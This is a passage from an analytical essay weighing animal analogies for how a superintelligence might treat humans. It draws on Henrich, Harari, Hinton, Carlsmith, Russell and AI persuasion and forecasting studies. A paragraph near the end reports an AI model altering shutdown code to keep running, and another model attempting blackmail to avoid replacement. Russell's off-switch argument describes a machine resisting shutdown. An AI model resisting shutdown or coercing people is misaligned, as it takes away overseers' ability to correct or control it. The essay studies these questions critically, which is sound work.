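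A system also does not have to be more capable than humans overall to defeat them, just as humans prevailed over bears without a better sense of smell. An AI that was very bad at folding laundry could still do a great deal of harm if it were very good at breaking into computers.

But an opponent with uneven abilities leaves its rivals more options than one that is better at everything. Alexander notes that for a long time after Kasparov's defeat, humans remained better than computers at some parts of chess. Players developed "anti-computer" strategies that steered the game towards those parts, and teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone. A chimpanzee can't turn a dispute with humans into a test of working memory, but people facing a strange intelligence might be able to choose a contest that suited them, if they found its weaknesses before it learned to compensate for them.

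## Whether intelligence is what gave humans their power

Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees, and people who compare humans facing superintelligence to either animal usually assume that intelligence gave humans this power. If something else did, a machine could be far more intelligent than people without gaining power over them. The assumption is hard to check because humans are the only species that has come to dominate all the others.

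### Clever animals that dominate nobody

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong essay, describes the chimpanzee comparison as compelling but tries "to do better than a sample size of 1". Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they don't control these cats, which sometimes kill them. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others.

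AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that elephants obviously have more control over their surroundings than gnats do. This may understate elephants' control, since they turn woodland into grassland by pushing over trees, but they can do that because they weigh several tonnes, not because they are intelligent.

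If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees and elephants should have a good deal of it, but they have very little. Perhaps intelligence brings great power only past some threshold that humans alone have crossed, or perhaps humans owe their power mainly to something else. Humans differ from other animals in so many ways that their case fits both explanations. It shows that one species can come to dominate the rest, which nobody could have known from looking at elephants, but it can't show whether there is another threshold above us or how far away it is. The LessWrong writer thinks there might be one between people and AI, but has seen no reason to be 90% confident of it.

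One reader of the essay suggested that cleverness often fails to settle a conflict because many conflicts resemble the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither swerves. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel will beat a much cleverer opponent, who can work out that swerving is now the only way to survive. In the reader's view, people who warn about AI tend to think of chess instead, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

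In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a similar game to explain why a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight. Let *V* be the value of the prize and *C* the harm from a serious injury. Aggressive animals do well against peaceful ones but badly against each other, so when *C* is larger than *V*, the share of aggressive animals settles at *V/C*. If the prize is worth 2 and the harm from an injury is 10, only a fifth of the animals will fight. This is some comfort about AI, but only while people can make a conflict damaging for it, which Hawking's ants could not do to humans.

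### Knowledge that no individual could invent

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known rival explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans owe their power to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. Among his examples are European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in Australia in 1861, in the country of the Yandruwandha people. They had been living partly on flour from nardoo, a local fern, and had probably skipped steps in the Yandruwandha recipe that make it safe. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but had not grown up learning how to live there.

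Henrich argues that culture also shaped the human brain. Cooking and grinding made food easier to digest, so our ancestors could manage with smaller guts and support larger brains, which made them better at learning from one another. Because the brain and culture each helped produce the other, it is hard to say how much of human power comes from each.

Grace illustrates the cultural account with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power probably came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Grace thinks individual human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing by itself, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She adds that today's geniuses don't live very differently from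 their neighbours, citing a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage far short of world domination.

Vinding applies his "zero-to-one" argument to technology as well as to physics. Many animals use sticks and stones, and some shape them, but only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors. A species can start doing this only once. After that it can harvest more energy or store more knowledge, but Vinding regards these as differences of quantity. He also points out that the leap took place over thousands of years between early humans and modern ones, not when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He thinks early humans could have learned mathematics if anyone had been there to teach it. People who credit the leap to the individual brain will therefore expect too much from a single machine that is more intelligent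 than a human.

The timing of humans' rise to power is good evidence for culture, though it is easy to exaggerate. Long before farming, humans had spread to nearly every kind of climate and probably helped to wipe out many of the largest animals they met. David Chapman therefore exaggerates when he writes in *Better without AI*, which a reader of the LessWrong essay quotes, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But the case for culture still holds, because these early humans relied on fire, spears and clothing, which are also part of cumulative culture.

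### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans are especially good at learning from one another, young children should show it before they have learned much. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, picking the larger of two amounts or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

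The children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time on the physical tasks, and the orangutans 59%. The children succeeded about 74% of the time on the social tasks, and both kinds of ape about half as often. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which let them acquire everything else.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison was unfair. The experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent with them. Unease can't explain the whole result, since the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks. But it must be harder to read the gaze of another species than that of your own, which may explain some of the gap on the social tasks.

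The result is also about toddlers. A human adult would do far better than any chimpanzee on the physical tasks, partly because the brain keeps developing and partly because adults have learned from other people, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes. One reader of the LessWrong essay claims that the individual intelligence of a human and a chimpanzee is "virtually the same". That goes well beyond what Herrmann found, because she compared small children with apes aged three and over and found a large difference in the skills that make culture possible.

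Chimpanzees have even seemed to beat adult humans at remembering numbers. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) taught chimpanzees in Kyoto to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. A young male called Ayumu got about 80% of these trials right, while university students got about 40%.

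But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people a lot of practice, both matched Ayumu's accuracy. The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which Vinding and others repeat, is therefore doubtful. Henrich's account requires only the more modest point that no individual, however good her memory, could invent what a society passes on.

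### What Tasmania may have lost

If power comes from shared knowledge, a group that becomes too small should be able to lose some of it, even if its members are as intelligent as ever. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland at least ten thousand years ago, and when Europeans arrived it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older sites but not at recent ones, and the islanders seem to have stopped eating fish nearly four thousand years ago.

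Henrich explains the loss with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people fall short, by a typical amount *α*. Their results also vary, by an amount *β*, so now and then someone surpasses the model. In a group of *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement. The skill grows only if the group's size, *N*, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 620 people for a fairly easy craft with *α/β* = 7, and about 4,550 for a harder one with *α/β* = 9. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the easy craft and slowly lose the hard one, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

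The archaeological case is disputed. Dwight Read (2006) replied that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on how risky their environment is, and that the islanders may have had better food than fish. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found the evidence for a general link between population and complex technology weak, and they doubted that people usually learn by copying the best performer. In support of the link, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations tended to have more kinds of fishing tools. Hawaii had 71 kinds for about 275,000 people, and Malekula had 13 for about 1,100. However, the sample is small, and the islands differ in more than population.

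I think Tasmania's later history is more instructive for the comparison with AI. British colonists arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years violence, disease and exile had destroyed most of the island's Aboriginal population. As with Europeans and Native Americans, the stronger side was no more intelligent than the weaker. Both peoples had language and inherited technology, so both had already taken Vinding's zero-to-one steps. The British advantage in weapons, ships and numbers was one of quantity, and it was enough to be catastrophic for the weaker side. Vinding may be right that nobody can repeat the original leap, but people would not be safe from a machine merely because its lead over them was also one of quantity.

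### A culture that machines can inherit

People who think intelligence explains human power can answer that culture depends on it. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees are badly built for speech, so this somewhat understates what she could learn. Still, something about the human brain lets children absorb what the people around them know. The cultural account is itself a claim about which mental abilities mattered, and learning from others was probably more important than solving problems alone.

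AI systems might be very good at that sort of learning. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that the systems behind chatbots take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They also point out that a human expert needs 20 to 30 years of training, while a program could copy itself in seconds or minutes.

Another reader notes that these systems depend heavily on human knowledge. An engineer in 1950 with the right code and computers, but no internet to train the system on, could not have got it to do very much. This supports the cultural account but also limits how reassuring it is, because humans took tens of thousands of years to build up their knowledge and a machine can start with most of what they wrote down. The LessWrong writer agrees that AI could be much better than people at accumulating knowledge, but isn't sure this would matter as much as the difference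 between accumulating knowledge and hardly accumulating it at all.

Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at both absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests. But she sees other obstacles to their gaining power. Some knowledge exists only in habits and customs, or in the layout of a factory whose owner couldn't explain it. Much of a person's power also depends on what society allows her to do. Even a clever person has little influence if nobody will employ, pay or listen to her. People could withhold jobs, pay and attention from AI systems too. If companies own the systems and keep what they earn, the systems would not grow rich by working.

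She also warns against comparing one machine with a whole society. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it still took several years even though the famously brilliant John von Neumann joined them. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to invent a better weapon by itself. In some cases, such as a mathematical problem just beyond the best living mathematician, a small advantage over one person is an advantage over everybody.

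This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single system that is slightly better than us. It is much weaker against a hundred thousand copies of that system working together, and Grace accepts that a large enough set of AI systems could make great progress. The systems would still need laboratories and materials, and how soon they got these would depend mostly on people.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence and its situation

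In November 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet used the cultural account to argue against superintelligence in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence exists only as part of a situation that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives, and that most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in our civilisation. Chollet concluded that improving one brain or one machine would not set off an intelligence explosion, because the rest of the situation would hold it back.

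Yudkowsky replied the following month. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recalls that he used the chimpanzee to counter several of Chollet's arguments. Not all humans achieve great things, but together they have reached the Moon, and no change in a chimpanzee's circumstances would get it there. If circumstances determined what intelligence could achieve, it would be hard to explain why humans built civilisation and chimpanzees didn't.

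Each of them has identified something necessary, since a human without culture achieves little, and so does a chimpanzee surrounded by culture. They disagree about whether intelligence or culture would limit a machine, and the answer probably varies from one task to another. In October 2017, a month before Chollet's essay, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used nothing from more than two thousand years of human play, so culture was evidently not a limit at Go.

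Go has fixed rules, however, and a program can play millions of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not let an unsafe car learn from its mistakes in traffic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this contrast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they expect most important uses of AI to be more like self-driving cars than Go.

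### Power that comes from technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual diagram that ranks species by intelligence. They think people should ask instead about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, despite having similar bodies and brains, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge, tools and technology. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

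If technology is the source of human power, then AI adds to that power, and a machine should be compared with a person who also has AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI would be more intelligent than people acting with its help. They still accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In their account, this could lead to disaster in two steps: greater capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on blocking the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful machine would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power, through measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

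*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that people must have used intelligence to develop technology. This is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they deny only that the individual brain explains the difference between ancient and modern humans. The paper's more damaging objection is that if the unit of comparison is a person plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person, and their claim becomes true by definition.

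In chess, such teams of a human and a computer remained stronger than the best programs for years after Kasparov's defeat, but by about 2013, according to the same reply, the human had become useless. The team was still as strong as the program, but only because the person did what the program suggested. A person in that position has power only in name, and keeps it only as long as the machine's advice serves his interests.

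Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this happened in chess. They attribute it to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas, and expect it to happen in few other real-world tasks. They believe that chance limits what anyone can achieve in many of these tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. They give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at either. By autumn 2026 there was evidence on both.

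### The forecasting prediction

Metaculus (2026), a website that runs forecasting competitions, reported in February 2026 that its selected professional forecasters still outperformed AI. It projected that AI would overtake its broader community by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

Progress seems to have been faster than that. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on its own changing set of questions.

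The cup does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They wrote about trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", with simple automated tools. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup ranks entrants separately, so it doesn't test programs against a team. Some of the questions were political, but others were about the price of oil or the spread of a virus. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, so a program that can read the news all night had a real advantage in speed.

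The July result is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since it involved superforecasters, but it found parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, defines this as the AI and the superforecasters being statistically indistinguishable. The forecaster considers the recent tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect parity if humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but we should also expect to see it briefly if AI is on its way to surpassing us.

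*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether much better forecasting is possible. A 2010 study found that prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on cinema takings, perhaps because little was left to predict. The essay argues that sports leagues deliberately make results uncertain, for instance by limiting what rich teams can spend, so even a large improvement in skill looks small there. It puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

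These contests also leave out some kinds of forecasting. The cup covers four months, while governments often need to look years ahead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the same blog, suggests that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A ruler who wanted to use forecasts to gain power would need answers to questions like that.

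So the prediction still stands, though it looks much less safe than it did in April 2025. *AI is Not Normal Technology* went too far in calling it already falsified, based on a trend that was expected to reach parity in 2027. Progress has, if anything, been faster than that trend implied, but the prediction fails only if AI clearly outperforms trained people and stays ahead.

### The persuasion prediction

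*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included untrained members of the public, who could win prizes of up to £10, and four world debating champions. Persuaders other than the untrained members of the public could win up to £1,000.

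| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters still wrote only about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

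This finding is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider speed irrelevant in most areas and named persuasion as one where people are near the limit of possible performance. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed, which let it fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false.

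But the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and people give up nothing when they change their mind about a policy in a survey. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this because it involved money. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

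Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed this kind of test. They discuss an earlier study in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, and object that people often donate willingly, so the study reveals little about whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The objection is stronger when the sum is £1, because a person who gives 50p to a children's charity has not obviously acted against her interests and may be glad she gave it.

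The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Someone who wanted to keep people acting against their interests might have to keep talking to them, although a program could do that more cheaply than a canvasser.

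*AI is Not Normal Technology* offers evidence closer to the wording of the prediction by citing reports of people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots contributed, these cases show that AI can help lead people to harm themselves. They don't show that AI is better at this than a skilled human manipulator, and the prediction is about that comparison. Researchers could hardly test it directly, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which AIs and professional swindlers tried to talk people out of their savings.

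## Livestock, predators and mothers: comparisons with other motives

A machine that is better than people at forecasting and persuasion could still treat them in very different ways. Hawking's dam builder has no use for the ants and wouldn't mind if they had never lived in the valley. A farmer would be ruined if his hens disappeared, and a mother would be desperate if her baby did. All three are far more capable than the creatures in their power. Switching from one comparison to another therefore changes the forecast for humans without adding any evidence about machines.

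### Harari's farm animals

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wonders how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people, and advises readers to look at how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins". The site Quotewise reproduces the passage, in which he admits that the analogy isn't perfect but calls it the best archetype "we can actually observe rather than just imagine". *Talk to the Animals* (2017), a blog post about the book, quotes his suggestion that people have become interested in lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one".

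Harari is thinking largely of farms. He has pointed out that chickens, cows and pigs are the most successful animals ever by numbers, but that individual animals suffer terribly as a result. A cow gets food, shelter, medicine and protection from wolves because the farmer wants her milk. If he doesn't value her welfare for its own sake, he is as indifferent to her as the dam builder is to the ants, but he needs her alive and producing, while the builder only needs the ants out of the way. The farm comparison therefore implies that humans would survive, possibly in enormous numbers, in conditions that suited the superintelligence rather than them.

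Harari's sentence is about cyborgs, which would be upgraded humans and might keep human appetites and habits, so our treatment of animals is fairly relevant evidence. The Financial Times' *Planet of the Apps* (2016), a review of the book, asks instead whether computers will treat us "as we treat chickens today". That comparison is harder to defend because computers don't eat, so anyone who predicts human livestock has to explain what the machine would want from us that it couldn't make more efficiently itself. The comparison is less apt for a superintelligence than for a powerful machine that still needs human workers.

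Harari also uses the comparison to argue for treating pigs better. Spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), a hostile review, quotes him asking whether it would be acceptable for an AI to exploit and kill humans to further its own needs. If not, despite the AI's superior intelligence and power, he asks why humans may do this to pigs. This argument doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence, and it isn't evidence that machines will treat people badly. The reviewer replies that Harari is an "evangelical vegan" who is certain that our successors will treat us as we have treated animals. Harari's wording is less certain than that, and being vegan doesn't make his argument wrong.

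Harari made two more comparisons at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In one, he said that horses can see people trade them for shiny coins but can't understand money. He thinks humans could be in the same position within ten years if AIs create a financial system too complicated for any human to understand. He was comparing the limits of what horses and humans can understand, and did not suggest that AIs would sell people.

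Harari's other story, which he called part myth and part history, was about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari argued that leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but don't see it when they bring in AI to fight their wars. The mercenaries' motive is conquest, unlike the farmer's or the dam builder's.

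### Hinton's chicken

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, prefers to compare humans to chickens. He told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) that people who wonder how it feels to live under something more intelligent should "ask a chicken".

He did not say what the chicken would answer. A hen in a battery cage and a hen kept as a family pet both live under more intelligent beings, but only the caged hen has much to complain about. Most listeners will probably think of the cage. Much like Bostrom's sentence about gorillas, however, the remark gives the stronger party no motive and predicts only that we would depend on that party.

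At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton said that we think ourselves more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider them worthy of rights, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). In a panel discussion at the festival, he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, now that humans may not remain the most intelligent. A rule that ranks creatures by intelligence suits us only while we rank first. But abandoning the rule might help chickens without giving a machine any reason to respect us.

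Hinton made other animal comparisons in Tenerife too. He illustrated the size of the capability gap by saying that rats will never understand prime numbers, and that machines may likewise come to understand things our brains can't. He also returned to a favourite comparison of his, a charming pet tiger cub that will one day be able to kill its owner. The obvious advice is to get rid of the cub, but Hinton thinks people won't get rid of AI because it offers them too much.

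### Carlsmith's bears

A grown tiger and the bear in Carlsmith's essay on the "artificial other" are both dangerous without being more intelligent than humans. Carlsmith likes the argument that a second advanced species would be scary, but he regrets how much it leaves out. He says that if people think of AI only as a tool or a competitor, they will approach it with fear and a wish for power. He would like more room for curiosity and respect, and he suggests the term "fellow creature".

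Carlsmith's gentlest example comes from the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. Craig Foster, a burned-out film-maker, dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa, where he meets a wary octopus. She eventually reaches out a tentacle to touch his hand, and soon she rides on it. Carlsmith admires the film but notes that Foster had little to fear from the octopus.

Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them, talking to them and filming himself saying that he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from Treadwell's footage, saw no kinship or mercy in one bear's face, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

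The bear killed Treadwell for food, not out of hatred. It had a use for him, as a farmer has for a hen, though it hadn't raised him and didn't need him alive. His death is a warning that even sincere affection may not be returned. Carlsmith thinks bears really are fellow creatures, and he doesn't conclude that Treadwell was wrong to look for one. But he thinks people must sometimes learn to see the same being as both a fellow creature and an enemy.

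He also thinks AIs will differ in an important way from Herzog's bear, which couldn't pretend to love Treadwell. Companies train AI systems to seem human, and a system might have reasons to seem more human than it is. Carlsmith expects a superintelligent system to understand people better than their friends or therapists do. Someone like Treadwell would be in more danger from it, because it could give him exactly the response he hoped for.

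Some of Carlsmith's readers object that AI isn't really alien, since it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Others answer that this isn't very reassuring, because the people in that writing include Stalin. Both can be right, since an AI could resemble us closely without caring about us at all.

Treadwell was more intelligent than the bear that killed him, so we can't learn anything about greater intelligence from this example. His death also gave bears no power over people, and the rangers who came to recover the bodies shot two bears.

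### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Many critics think these comparisons implicitly attribute an animal's ambitions to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in 2015, replying to the same Edge question as Tegmark. He thought people who fear an AI takeover give the machine the psychology of an alpha male. He argued that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that tyrants are a product of natural selection in one kind of primate. He wondered why nobody expected AI to develop along female lines, good at solving problems and with no desire to rule.

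*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, develops the objection with more biology. Our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain status and have children, so people easily confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. But intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Even the simplest animals evolved a wish to survive, because those that had it left more descendants. AI did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun conclude that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

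They suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not link intelligence with dominance at all. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, which makes Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone matters more than intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. LeCun has since compared AI to a politician's staff, who are often more intelligent than their boss and mostly don't want the job. (Some staff do. Stalin rose to power from an administrative post in the Communist Party.)

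Quillette (2017) argues that the dog is a better model. People bred dogs to serve them and will build AI to do the same, so conquest and aggression won't appear by accident. The article is right that designers have choices, but dog breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and they were always smarter than their dogs.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Most people who warn about superintelligence agree, and this is partly why they worry. If a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, nobody can count on its intelligence to make it kind.

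Their usual answer to the objection is that indifference can cause harm without any drive to dominate, as in the anthill example. In another example, orangutans have lost much of their forest to palm oil planters who simply want the land and have no interest in ruling over apes.

The claim about survival is more contentious. Soon after the article appeared, Russell answered it in a public discussion on Facebook. He imagined a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would disable the person. The robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the chance that the person switches it off on the way. The robot's expected score is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. It will therefore press the button for any *p* above 0, without any survival instinct or wish for power.

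LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. With a penalty *k* for pressing the button, the robot scores 1 − *k* if it presses and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone as long as *k* is larger than *p*. LeCun's answer works for a button that the designers have thought of, but Russell's concern is that a superintelligent machine would find others.

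There is some evidence that AI systems can resist being switched off without having evolved. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had altered shutdown code to keep itself running, despite clear instructions, according to RNZ. In another test that year, a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair after learning it was about to be replaced. Such tests cannot establish Harari's claim that AI agents have acquired "the will to survive", because researchers designed them to provoke this behaviour, and the systems may have been trying to finish a task or imitating stories about machines. But the tests make it unsafe to assume that only natural selection can produce a machine that resists its operators.

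### What farming and conquest still require

The reply about indifference protects some of the comparisons much better than others.

| Comparison | What the stronger party wants | Does it need a drive to dominate? | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam builder and ants | The valley | No | Its plans conflict with our needs |
| Farmer and hens | Eggs and meat | No | It has a lasting use for people |
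| Mercenaries and Britons | A rich country | Not necessarily | It wants resources for itself |
| Two species competing to be first | To be the dominant species | Yes | It values dominance |

A farmer cages hens because it makes eggs cheaper. He needn't enjoy ruling over them, so the objection about dominance doesn't apply to him. But nobody would build a henhouse out of indifference alone, without wanting eggs. A machine that gave no weight to our welfare and had no use for us would likewise have no reason to farm us.

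Pinker's point about alpha males applies to only some comparisons with conquest. In Harari's story the mercenaries want the land, and they might have taken it without any desire to humiliate the Britons. An AI that sought control only because control was useful could behave in the same way, and Pinker's point would not apply to it. However, the mercenaries already had ambitions of their own when Vortigern hired them. Any ambitions an AI has come from its training, so the story doesn't show that it will have them. Pinker's objection applies in full when a speaker imagines machines that want to come first for its own sake, as Altman did when he wrote about two species that both want the same thing.

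The dam builder comparison best fits how the computer scientist Ben Goertzel described the motive behind the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026. "These models are not evil. They're amoral," he said, as Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI*. He thought the models were just trying to complete their goals, and he wanted developers to make AI care about humanity.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton compares humans facing superintelligence to a baby with its mother. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He expected such systems to manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, according to Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*. He therefore gave up on making them submissive and proposed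 giving them "maternal instincts". His reason, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, is that a mother "being controlled by her baby" is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

Hinton has kept to the idea since. In 2026 he told an audience in Toronto, "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. According to one of his slides, such an AI would want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he told The Telegraph, in an interview published on 19 October, that humanity would be "toast" unless AI really cared about us.

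The mother is a good counterexample to the view that the more intelligent party always gets its way, because a baby's cry can get her out of bed at three in the morning. But it is too strong to say that the baby controls her, since she still decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sees a doctor. Babies also grow up, and good mothers help them become independent. If machines stayed ahead of us, we would remain dependent on them, however much they loved us. That would be far better than the fate of the ants, but it would leave the autonomy half of Russell's gorilla problem unsolved.

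The comparison also has much the same weakness that Zador and LeCun find in the image of the power-hungry robot. Evolution gave animals parental care for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the reason into a short formula. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, *r* is a half, so such a gene spreads if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. An AI has no genes in common with us. If the lack of an evolutionary history means that it need not want to dominate us, it also means that it need not want to look after us.

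Hinton can answer that he never expected maternal care to appear by itself. He proposes building it, whereas critics of the power-hungry robot are attacking a prediction. That difference makes his mistake, if it is one, much smaller, but he still has a goal and no method. He admitted in Las Vegas that it wasn't clear how to do it technically, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK adds that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would put human safety first.

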